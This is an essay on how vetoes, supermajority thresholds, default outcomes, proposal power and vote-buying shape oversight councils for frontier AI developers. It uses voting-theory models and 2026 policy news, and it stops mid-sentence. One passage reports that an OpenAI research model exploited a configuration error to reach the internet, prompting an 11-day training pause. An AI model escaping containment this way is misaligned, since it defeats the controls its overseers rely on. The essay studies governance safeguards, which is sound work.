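# Vetoes and Supermajorities in the Governance of Powerful AI Developers

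## How vetoes and voting thresholds divide control over AI development

A veto right lets one party stop a decision that the others want. A supermajority is a voting threshold above one half, such as two thirds or 85%. Constitutions, company charters and treaties have long used both to keep any single party from deciding alone. Several proposals would now apply them to frontier developers, the companies or projects that build the most capable AI models of their time. In the United States, those developers still make most important decisions themselves. Six technology chief executives signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, but it is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

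Control over AI development involves five kinds of decision. A developer decides whether to start a large training run, whether to release the resulting model, and where the model's weights go (the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them can run it). Someone must be able to stop a system that is already running. Someone can also change the rules for all of these decisions, which is easy to overlook. If a charter requires four votes out of five for a release but lets three members rewrite the charter, those three can approve a release by changing the rule first.

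A late refusal is more useful for some of these decisions than for others. A developer can pause or postpone a training run. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. But nobody can recall a model's weights once outsiders have copied them.

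According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September 2026. The company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, tested its own repairs and resumed on 1 October. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

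Requiring a second party to approve such a restart could be justified even if OpenAI's judgment was sound, because the company that decided the repairs were good enough also had the most to gain from restarting. Competition is another reason to require outside approval. InfoCom reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. But each added approver can also refuse a safe or necessary step. How often unsafe steps are approved, and how often safe or necessary ones are blocked, depends on the voting threshold.

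### The devices

The veto right is the most direct of the four main devices. If a club's cheques need two signatures, each signatory can veto its spending. A supermajority requirement spreads the blocking power over a group. Overriding a US president's veto takes two thirds of both houses of Congress, so more than one third of either house can uphold the veto.

Some institutions have one body propose options and another vote on them. In many universities, a search committee draws up a shortlist and the department votes on it. The committee can keep candidates it dislikes off the ballot even if it has no vote in the final decision. This control over which options come to a vote is called proposal power. A seat-diversity rule limits how many seats one nationality, employer or interest may fill. For example, US law lets one political party hold at most three of the five seats on the Securities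 and Exchange Commission.

In weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, as shareholders do. A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. For example, an amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons.

Engineers tend to write thresholds as k-of-n approval, meaning that an action needs the consent of at least k out of n named parties. The notation makes it easy to find the blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal keeps a proposal below its threshold. With one vote each, it is

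$$n - k + 1.$$

In a council of five, a threshold of three leaves a blocking minority of three. A threshold of four lowers it to two. At five it is one, and every member has a veto. So unanimity and universal veto are the same rule, though a charter can also hand a veto to one named party and leave the rest to vote by simple majority. (An abstention counts as a refusal here, because the rule counts only consents.)

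A body that uses vetoes or supermajorities can be captured, meaning that it formally serves many parties but in practice serves one. Appointments, money and control of information can all cause capture. The body can also become deadlocked, meaning that no option can pass, even one that most members prefer to doing nothing. The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the standard account of deadlock in *Veto Players*. He defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed for a change, and argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their views diverge. He calls the result "stability", a neutral term that doesn't imply the existing policy is good or bad.

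### What happens when nobody decides

The effect of every device above depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the body reaches no decision. Under a halting rule, development continues unless a body stops it, while under a permission rule it is forbidden unless a body permits it.

Suppose a council of five oversees one developer. Motions pass with three votes, but one member, A, can veto any motion. The developer wants to begin a large training run.

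| Rule | Motion before the council | Other four members | Member A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | Stop the run | In favour | Vetoes | The run goes ahead |
| Permission | Permit the run | In favour | Vetoes | The run stays forbidden |

Member A has the same legal power in both rows. Because a veto blocks motions, it can only protect the default, which is development in the upper row and the ban in the lower row.

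A veto can therefore be useless to the party that asked for it. Suppose A alone thinks the run is dangerous, and the council works under a halting rule. Nobody has proposed stopping the run, so A has nothing to veto and, like any other member, needs two more votes to stop it. A government that negotiates hard for a veto over an AI body, believing the veto will let it stop development, may instead have gained the power to block attempts to stop it.

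Thresholds work the same way. If the council's threshold rises from three votes to four, any two members can keep a run going under the halting rule or keep it forbidden under the permission rule. Whether a four-fifths threshold is cautious therefore depends on the motion to which it applies. The rule also determines what happens in a deadlock. Suppose three members want to suspend the run until inspectors have visited, two want a permanent cap on its size, and neither group will vote for the other's motion. At a threshold of four, neither motion passes. Under the halting rule, the run then continues even though all five members wanted some limit on it.

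Bills now in circulation in Washington mostly require more than one party's consent to halt a model. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, as summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could seek to block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The risk must be foreseeable and near-term, exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If either the department or the judge refuses, the model stays in use. Dividing power this way makes intervention rarer, which may well be what a drafter worried about political interference wants. Requiring two consents to release a model would have the opposite effect, because either party could stop the release.

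Others would set the default differently. Amodei's later proposals include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A waiting period forbids development for a fixed time, then permits it without a vote. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI that no committee could lift. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. These camps disagree largely about which outcome should need no votes.

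When a party withholds its consent, the default can be tighter restrictions rather than a complete shutdown. For example, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a chip scheme in which a device whose current rules expire falls back on a stricter baseline set. Major states would probably still not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, as the paper acknowledges.

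### Advice and consent

A developer subject to a binding veto must wait for an answer and obey a refusal, while a developer that receives advice must, at most, listen to it. The two arrangements can look alike on an organisation chart, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the developer goes ahead anyway.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give one department binding power and other officials only an advisory role. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, who could not block the order. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing,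 in systems that a company offers to third parties. It might therefore not have covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, which began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

Outside evaluators mostly have an advisory role rather than a veto. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would embed them in AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomes outside scrutiny but doubts that testers can change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them. Advice can embarrass a company, and it leaves a record for courts and legislators. But an evaluator who finds a serious fault and cannot delay the release depends on somebody else to act.

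### The argument for an institutional veto

The fullest recent argument for turning advice into refusal comes from Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, which appeared in March. Their subject is the military use of AI research. They want universities, funders and repositories to create committees with protected authority to block the transfer or deployment of research when a credible risk appears, such as its use in weapons without meaningful human control. Inquiry and publication would stay free. (The paper is not consistent about this. One of its model grant conditions requires committee review before publication.)

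They give three reasons why ethics review fails without the authority to stop a project. Responsibility is spread over so many offices that none has both the power and the duty to stop one. Institutions that hold back lose money to those that don't. And institutions come to produce paperwork showing that someone considered the risks, instead of changing their decisions.

A small mathematical model accompanies the argument. In a chain of $n$ actors, the enforceable share of responsibility is $\alpha^{n-1}/n$, where $\alpha$ is each actor's probability of coordinating. With the paper's default values, $n = 6$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the share is about 0.13. Competition lowers voluntary restraint to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies these two figures, so even perfect ethics documentation prevents only about 2% of the harm. With a veto, the enforceable share becomes 1, and restraint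 becomes whatever level the veto is assumed to enforce. If that level is 0.9, the veto prevents 90% of the harm. Because both of those numbers are inputs, the model states the argument neatly but provides no evidence that a real committee would prevail.

The evidence, such as it is, lies in three comparisons.

The number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, while forecasts had predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. Sahoo and colleagues credit mandatory inspections and automatic consequences, but the gap between forecast and outcome doesn't show how much of the restraint the treaty caused. Calling the consequences "automatic" is also hard to defend, because the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report but cannot impose sanctions. It must refer violations to the UN Security Council, where, as Sahoo and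 colleagues concede, states with vetoes can shield themselves and their allies. This matches the upper row of the table above, with sanctions as the motion and a veto protecting the accused. Model weights are also harder to track than uranium. Inspectors can account for fissile material by the kilogram, but the paper's substitute, logs of who downloads a model, fails once someone redistributes a copy, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

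Research ethics boards are the better comparison. US institutions that receive federal research money must have a board that reviews studies on human subjects, and no such study may begin until the board approves it. This is a permission rule that applies before anyone has spent much money or harmed anyone, and it would suit the decision to start a training run. The incentive to comply carries over less well, because a company that spends more than a billion dollars a year of its own money on AI research has much less reason than a university to fear losing federal grants. The boards also consider only risks to a study's participants, while the people a dangerous model might harm are mostly outsiders. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, along with the boards' uneven quality and capture by their host institutions.

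The paper does not discuss how its own design reverses the default that gives ethics boards their strength. When a university receives defence funding, the proposed veto committee has 30 days to decide, and if it reaches no decision, the grant goes ahead, even if the committee never met. The sample charter requires five votes out of eight for a veto, so a tie lets a project through. Community representatives hold two of the eight seats and would need three allies to block anything, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's demand that affected populations directly hold veto authority. The lenient default guards against committees that suppress legitimate research, a reasonable concern the paper raises, but it also makes the veto a halting rule with a fairly high threshold.

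Export controls, the last comparison, are a permission rule with heavy penalties, up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. They suit the movement of weights or chips across a border but do little to control domestic training runs. They also do not divide consent, because one government issues the licence. Encryption, which the paper cites as a success, is an awkward example because strong encryption software spread abroad during the 1990s despite the controls, and the US government relaxed most of them in 2000. Model weights are also files and could spread in the same way.

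The proposal's scope also makes it hard to apply to frontier developers. Apart from its check on incoming grants, the veto in *Dial E* begins at transfer and deployment. OpenAI's research model reached the internet in September 2026 before the company had transferred it to anyone, so a second party with a veto only over release would have had no decision to block.

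## How the threshold trades dangerous approvals against paralysis

Even a second party that has a decision to block can decide wrongly, and its voting threshold affects which mistake it makes more often. Suppose a council of nine works under a permission rule, with one vote per member. (Unequal votes would require an index of voting power instead of a head count.) Some of its proposals are safe and some are dangerous, and nobody can tell for certain which are which. Each member votes yes to a safe proposal with probability 0.8 and to a dangerous one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. These probabilities are invented to represent decent judges who still make plenty of mistakes.

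If a proposal needs at least $k$ of $n$ votes, and each member votes yes with probability $p$, it passes with probability

$$P(k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Each term is the chance of exactly $j$ yes votes. With $n = 9$, the results are:

| Votes needed | Safe proposals approved | Dangerous proposals approved | Best if one wrong approval is as bad as this many wrong refusals |
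|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 6 of 9 | 91.4% | 2.5% | 0.9 to 8.4 |
| 7 of 9 | 73.8% | 0.4% | 8.4 to 78 |
| 8 of 9 | 43.6% | 0.04% | 78 to 731 |
| 9 of 9 | 13.4% | 0.002% | 731 to about 6,800 |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six is a good trade because it eliminates three quarters of the dangerous approvals and blocks about 7 more safe proposals in 100. Raising it from eight to nine blocks 30 more safe proposals in 100 but only about 4 more dangerous ones in 10,000.

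The last column assumes that safe and dangerous proposals are equally common. Raising the threshold from $k$ to $k+1$ changes the result only when exactly $k$ members vote yes. The change is therefore worthwhile if

$$w > \left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{9-k},$$

where $w$ is the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a wrong refusal. The right-hand side grows about ninefold with each extra vote, so a disaster nine times as bad justifies a threshold only one vote higher. Above a ratio of about 6,800, even nine yes votes are too weak as evidence, and the council should refuse everything. Someone who thinks that one wrong approval could end civilisation would do better, on these numbers, to ask for a ban than for a stricter council. If only one proposal in ten is dangerous, every boundary in the column rises ninefold.

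Better evidence reduces one error without increasing the other, which changing the threshold cannot do. If inspections lower each member's chance of backing a dangerous proposal from 0.3 to 0.2, a council that requires six votes of nine approves 0.3% of dangerous proposals instead of 2.5%, and still approves 91.4% of safe ones. Requiring a seventh vote achieves a similar reduction but blocks almost 18 more safe proposals in every 100.

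The default outcome matters at least as much as the threshold. If seven votes are needed to stop a project rather than to approve it, the same nine people, with the same judgment, let a dangerous project continue 54% of the time instead of 0.4%.

All these figures assume that members vote independently. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that this is also the standard assumption in the formal study of verdicts. If eight members copied the ninth, or someone had bought their votes, every threshold would produce the same 80% and 30%.

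### When one party is enough

At a threshold of one, which the table omits, a dangerous proposal passes 96% of the time. No sensible charter would adopt that threshold, but it applies in effect whenever any one of several actors can go ahead alone, such as when any one of nine companies could release the same dangerous model.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this problem with a short model. Each of $N$ agents estimates the value of an initiative to the common good and acts if the estimate is positive. An estimate is the true value plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent wrongly sees a benefit about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of them does so is

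$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^N,$$

or about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. Nobody in the model is selfish, and nobody's estimates lean towards action. The trouble is that the most optimistic estimate decides, and the largest of many errors tends to be large.

Vetoes produce the same curse in reverse, because one agent's misjudgment can block a good initiative. If any of five agents can spoil an initiative whose true value is +1, it fails 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it. The council of nine has the same problem if it requires unanimity. It would reject 87% of safe proposals, even though each member would approve four out of five.

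The paper's most practical remedy is a majority vote among those able to act, with everyone bound by the result. The vote in effect follows the median estimate, which one wild misjudgment cannot move far. In the paper's five-agent model, majority voting does nearly as well as perfect knowledge. But that model assumes symmetric gains and losses. When the worst outcome would do far more harm than the best would do good, the cost ratio $w$ favours a threshold above a bare majority.

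An agent can also correct for the curse on her own, by asking what the initiative is worth if everyone else has judged the other way. When true values average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule is to act only on estimates above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. By symmetry, each of four veto holders should refuse only when her estimate is below −1, so she ought to let through some proposals she considers mildly harmful. This advice is uncomfortable for a safety-minded director, and it holds only if her colleagues are about as competent and public-spirited as she is. Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can do such calculations in practice.

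"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also raises a difficulty about who should vote. Some parties lack the means to carry out an initiative only because they thought it was a bad idea. If only those with the means can vote, these skeptics are left out and the vote is biased towards going ahead. A council of frontier developers would have this flaw. A council in one country also wouldn't remove the unilateralist's curse between countries, because the most optimistic government could still go ahead.

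*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, objects that history does not support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access would presumably have opposed the leak if polled. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies suppressed independent action so heavily that some extra unilateralism did them good. The reply is reasonable, but it means the remedy depends on how strongly a field already discourages acting alone. Frontier AI, where companies race for customers and prestige, probably discourages it very little.

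### The cost of reaching agreement

Errors are only part of the problem, because people who agree on all the facts can still want different things. The classic treatment is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They consider a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which future votes she will win. She faces two costs. Other people may impose decisions on her that she dislikes, and this expected cost falls as the threshold rises, reaching zero at unanimity, where she can refuse. Reaching a decision also takes time and bargaining, and this cost rises with the threshold. It climbs steeply near unanimity, where every member can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimises the sum:

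$$\min_k \; \big[\, E(k) + D(k) \,\big],$$

where $E$ stands for the imposed costs and $D$ for the decision costs.

This sum gives no special reason to set the threshold at one half. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to choose high thresholds for decisions that could hurt them badly and low ones for routine business, which would mean a higher threshold for releasing a model's weights than for approving a budget. A council might also need a lower threshold in an emergency, when every hour of bargaining does harm.

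The weak point is the claim that unanimity reduces the harm people suffer from others to zero, because a veto can only protect the default outcome. The political scientist Douglas Rae made this objection in the 1970s. If a factory is already covering its neighbours in smoke, a unanimity rule lets its owner veto any remedy.

Even when bargaining is difficult, members may eventually agree. Tsebelis's account of veto players, introduced earlier, covers cases in which they cannot agree however long they talk. Suppose each of the nine members wants training paused for a different whole number of months, from 2 to 10, and prefers the option closest to that number. A 4-month pause is already in force, and changing it takes seven votes. Six members want a longer pause and two want a shorter one. Neither group has seven votes, so the pause stays at 4 months even though two thirds of the council would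 prefer 5.

The same reasoning shows which existing pauses the council cannot change. At a threshold of five votes, it cannot change a 6-month pause, the median wish, but it can change any other. At six votes, it cannot change any pause from 5 to 7 months. The range widens to 4 to 8 months at seven votes and 2 to 10 months at nine. In general, for $n$ members and a threshold of $k$ votes, the range runs from wish number $n-k+1$ to wish number $k$, with the wishes in ascending order.

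Under unanimity, deadlock depends more on how far apart the veto holders' preferences are than on how many veto holders there are. If nine members want between 2 and 10 months, any setting in that range is frozen, because at least one member would object to changing it. A tenth who wants 5 months changes nothing, because others already object to every move that she would oppose, an effect Tsebelis calls absorption. A tenth who wants 24 months extends the top of the frozen range from 10 months to 24. Two veto holders who want 1 month and 24 months can therefore freeze a wider range than nine who want between 2 and 10. Adding like-minded signatories to a charter creates less deadlock, and less protection, than their number suggests.

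The example leaves out side payments, but a veto holder might accept a pause she dislikes in return for money, access or a favour on another vote. In *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, Anesi and Bowen model a committee that repeatedly chooses between a risky reform and a safe alternative. If members can redistribute even a little of the gains, any voting rule without veto players can produce the best amount of experimentation. With veto players, members must be able to redistribute enough of the gains, and a small share may not be sufficient. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a state with a veto over a joint AI project will ask for a substantial share of the benefits before agreeing to anything risky.

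### Who writes the proposal

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much proposal power is worth to its holder, with local school budgets in mind. A superintendent who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure, and residents either accept it or fall back on a level the law has already set. Without rival proposals, the voter in the middle cannot hold out for the figure she wants, so she will accept anything she likes at least as much as the fallback.

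At a threshold of five, the council's deciding voter is the member who wants a 6-month pause. Assume that she dislikes a pause that is too long as much as one that is too short by the same amount. (The exact figures here need this symmetry, but Romer and Rosenthal's general result does not.) A proposer who wants 12 months makes the only offer. If the default is no pause, it is 6 months shorter than she wants, so she will accept anything up to 12 months, and the proposer gets the full 12. If the default is a 4-month pause, it is only 2 months too short, so she will accept no more than 8. For a default $q$ below her preferred length $m$, the longest pause she accepts is $2m - q$.

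A higher threshold changes the deciding voter. If a proposal needs seven votes, the proposer must satisfy the member who wants 4 months, and if it needs nine, the member who wants 2 months.

| Votes needed | Longest pause passed if the default is none | Longest pause passed if the default is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 6 of 9 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 7 of 9 | 8 months | No change |
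| 9 of 9 | 4 months | No change |

So a supermajority restrains the proposer, but combined with a tolerable default it can prevent any change at all.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may do better if the superintendent can levy some tax without asking them, because he can then no longer threaten to leave the schools with nothing. They call this conclusion "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". In AI governance, a harsh default could unexpectedly benefit the developer. Suppose a council must accept or reject a licence that the developer has drafted, and rejection means a total ban. Members who want moderate limits may prefer a lax licence to no AI at all. The permission rule still protects against the worst proposals, but a council that cannot amend a draft or invite a rival one will concede more than it needs to.

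Oregon provided a fairly direct test. Before 1987, its school districts often fell back on zero or very low spending when voters rejected a levy. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's nominal spending. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the change sharply limited the districts' ability to threaten voters with the fallback. Two of the three researchers helped invent the theory, but the change in the law came from outside their model, so the result is better evidence than most.

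*Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) models bargaining in a committee where one member holds a veto. In this model, members without a veto end up with nothing. They undercut one another because any of them can be replaced, while every agreement needs the veto holder's consent. Winter examines deadlines and extra seats without vetoes as ways to reduce the veto holder's advantage.

Laboratory evidence points in a similar direction. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) found that committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without one. The veto also substantially increased the proposer's power, and members without a veto were much more willing to compromise. In the version of the experiment that *Essays on veto bargaining games* (Sung, 2007) describes, members divided a sum of money that shrank whenever a proposal failed,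 by 50% in urgent committees and by 5% in others.

So a seat with both a veto and the right to propose is worth more than either power alone suggests, and a drafter who must grant both would be wise to give them to different parties. The experiment is a limited guide to safety decisions because its subjects were dividing money and had no dangerous option to detect. It measured the drawbacks of a veto but could not measure its main benefit. Its results apply best to bargaining over shares of computing power or revenue.

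### Voting against one's own evidence

The table for the council of nine also assumed sincere voting, in which each member votes as her own evidence suggests, but unanimity gives a thoughtful member a reason to vote otherwise.

Her vote changes the result only if the other eight have all voted yes, since otherwise the proposal fails anyway, so she should decide as if they have. If her evidence is unfavourable and the others are voting sincerely, there are eight favourable judgments against one, and the odds that the proposal is safe are about 731 to 1. She should then vote yes despite her doubts, unless she thinks a wrong approval is at least 731 times as bad as a wrong refusal. But every other doubter can reason the same way, and if they do, eight yes votes are no longer strong evidence that the proposal is safe.

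Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) developed this argument for juries in *Convicting the Innocent*, with conviction in place of approval. They show that requiring unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals, and that larger juries may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

The effect on the council is large. Suppose members think the two errors equally bad, and safe and dangerous proposals are equally common. Under unanimity, voting settles where a member with unfavourable evidence is indifferent between yes and no, and votes yes about 73% of the time. The council then approves 60% of safe proposals and 15% of dangerous ones, up from 0.002% in the table. A threshold of six approves 91.4% of safe proposals and 2.5% of dangerous ones, and gives no member a reason to vote against her evidence. When members share aims, the threshold that best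 fits their view of the two errors is also the one at which voting honestly serves those aims.

The size of the problem depends on how members weigh the two errors. If they consider a wrong approval 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, a doubter votes yes only 14% of the time, and unanimity approves about 0.025% of dangerous proposals. That is 13 times the figure in the table but still very low. So Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument is most worrying for a council whose members worry much less about danger than the people who wrote its charter.

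Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way, using groups of three and six. Each group had one of two jars, one with seven red balls and three blue and the other with three red and seven blue, and its members had to decide which jar they had. Each subject privately drew a ball and then voted. Some groups used majority rule, and others used a rule that required unanimity to choose the red jar, the equivalent of conviction.

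Under unanimity, theory predicts that subjects who drew blue will vote red 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The observed rates were about 36% and 48%, a much smaller increase than predicted. The theory also predicts that wrong verdicts for red will rise from 14% to 19% as the group grows from three to six, but in the laboratory they fell. The experiment therefore supports the claim that unanimity leads people to vote against their own evidence, but casts doubt on the more alarming claim that larger groups reach more wrong verdicts for red. It also used students, small payments and evidence of known quality, whereas members of an AI council would argue about how good the evidence was.

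The voters would also argue before voting. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, adds two features of real juries to the model, discussion and the possibility of a mistrial. If a single dissent leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, a doubtful juror no longer has to choose between convicting someone and setting them free. If jurors can compare evidence first, they can all vote based on the combined evidence. Under conditions Coughlan identifies, sincere voting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it, and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

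In the council of nine, members who weighed both errors equally and reported their evidence honestly would approve whenever at least six of the nine judgments were favourable. All nine would then vote yes, so the formal threshold would hardly matter, and even a unanimity rule would give the 91.4% and 2.5% shown in the six-vote row.

Some of the subjects in Guarnaschelli and colleagues' experiment could share what they knew in a non-binding straw poll before the vote. Most reported their ball truthfully, then tended to vote with the result of the poll. But they all wanted to name the right jar. A company director and a government's delegate may want different things, and a member who expects to be overruled has a motive to exaggerate or withhold what she knows. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) reports that Timothy Feddersen has also doubted whether unanimity encourages discussion as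 well as people suppose. When discussion takes time, a group may stop talking once it has the votes it needs, which restores some of the threshold's influence.

A change to the ballot may help where honest discussion is unlikely. Under unanimity, a member with a mild doubt can express it only by blocking the proposal. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested majority rule with veto power, under which members can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto. A proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it. This rule outperformed unanimity in the laboratory, as their theory had predicted, because members could register unfavourable evidence without blocking the proposal. Every member can still veto a proposal, so the rule does not prevent deadlock among members who want incompatible things.

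## How one party gains control of a body built for many

When it needs seven votes, the council of nine approves only 0.4% of dangerous proposals, but that figure assumes nine people who judge for themselves. Suppose one actor, perhaps a government or a developer, controls five seats and wants approval. Its members always vote yes, so a proposal needs just two votes from the other four. If those four still judge independently, and each backs a dangerous proposal with probability 0.3, at least two will do so with probability

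$$1 - 0.7^4 - 4(0.3)(0.7)^3 \approx 0.35.$$

The charter still requires seven votes of nine, but an actor that controls five seats needs only two of the other four members to approve a decision. To block a decision, it needs to control only three seats, because the remaining six members cannot reach seven votes.

| Seats one actor controls | Dangerous proposals approved if it wants approval | Safe proposals approved if it wants refusal |
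|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 16.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 0% |

Independence therefore matters as much as the number of seats. A council of five independent members with a threshold of four would approve 74% of safe proposals and 3% of dangerous ones, which is far better than a council of nine in which five members take instructions. A stricter threshold helps against an actor that wants approval. Under unanimity, an actor controlling five of the nine seats would get only 0.8% of dangerous proposals through, but an actor controlling any single seat could block everything.

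The obvious defence is a seat-diversity rule, which caps the number of seats any one group can hold. To stop a group from blocking decisions alone, the cap must be lower than the blocking minority. That minority is three here, so no nationality or employer could hold more than two seats. Some real caps are looser, such as the party limit at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which allows one party a majority and guarantees the other only a hearing.

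Caps also apply only to things a drafter can check, such as passports and employment contracts. Two allied governments with two seats each can combine their four votes to block any proposal. Nine members of nine nationalities may all own shares in the same developer. A cap also doesn't prevent someone from buying members' votes after their appointment.

### Why a committee can be cheaper to bribe than one person

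*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that bribing a group of voters can cost almost nothing. In its example, three neighbours jointly own a green space, and a property developer wants to buy it for a very low price and build on it. The sale needs two of their three votes and would leave each neighbour worse off by $\theta$. The buyer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus $\theta$ if that vote is decisive.

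If the other two neighbours vote the same way, each neighbour's own vote doesn't change the outcome, so he may as well vote yes and take the penny. If they split, his vote decides, but the developer will compensate him in full. Voting yes is better in every case, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, and the developer owes three pennies. If one neighbour had owned the land alone, the developer would have had to pay him at least $\theta$.

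The same offer works on the council of nine at any threshold below nine. If seven votes are needed and all nine members vote yes, no member could have changed the result alone, so the buyer pays nine pennies. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the buyer pays $9\theta$.

Unanimity gives no such protection against a buyer who wants a proposal rejected. One no vote is enough to reject it, so the buyer can make the reverse offer to two members. Both vote no, so neither vote is decisive, and the buyer again pays very little.

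Free capture depends on strong assumptions. The buyer must see how everyone voted and be able to make believable promises. Members must care about the result but not about their own votes, and they must be unable to make binding agreements with each other. With secret ballots, the buyer can pay only according to the result, and winning over the three neighbours costs about $2\theta$. Public votes let the buyer check what she paid for, but they also let voters or employers punish a member who supports a bad proposal. If each neighbour loses $\varphi$ in reputation or conscience by voting yes, the buyer must pay the smaller of $3\varphi$ and $2(\theta + \varphi)$.

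Dal Bó recommends keeping votes secret unless members face strong pressure from people who can tell a good vote from a bad one. That condition is hard for an AI council to meet. If outsiders cannot judge whether a model is safe, publishing the votes helps a briber more than it helps the public.

Dal Bó also considers a committee that can switch to unanimity, by secret ballot, before voting on the main question. The buyer can then no longer capture the committee for free, because members prefer to make their own votes decisive. But if the switch needs everyone's consent, the buyer can prevent it by fully compensating one member. An easier switch makes capture more expensive, although a rule that lets any member impose unanimity gives every member a veto. Charters should generally make their own rules hard to change, but his result suggests setting a low threshold for tightening the approval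 rule and a high one for loosening it.

### What nine votes cost

Payments that depend on how everyone else voted are hard to arrange discreetly, so *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) considers only offers of a fixed sum for a yes vote. Each member knows her own loss if the proposal passes, but the buyer and the other members know only the range it falls in. The buyer wants to be certain that the proposal will pass, even if members respond to the offers in the way that is worst for the buyer.

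In a committee of three that needs two votes, let losses be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. Buying two members outright costs 2, because either of them might have a loss close to 1. Now suppose the buyer makes an offer to all three, and each accepts if her loss is below some cutoff $v$. A member's vote decides the matter only if exactly one of the others accepts, which has probability $2v(1-v)$. For a member right at the cutoff, the expected loss from voting yes is

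$$v \times 2v(1-v) = 2v^2(1-v),$$

which never exceeds $8/27$. If the buyer offers slightly more than that, no cutoff can hold and everyone accepts. The total is about 0.89, less than half the price of buying two members. The extra bribe makes each vote less likely to matter, and so cheaper.

A buyer in this model always bribes at least about 50% more members than the threshold requires, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. At seven votes of nine, she bribes all nine. She also bribes more members when their losses vary more widely, and when losses range evenly from 0 to 1 she bribes the whole committee, however large it is. In that case, Louis-Sidois and Musolff's results give a total cost, for any threshold $k$ below $n$, of

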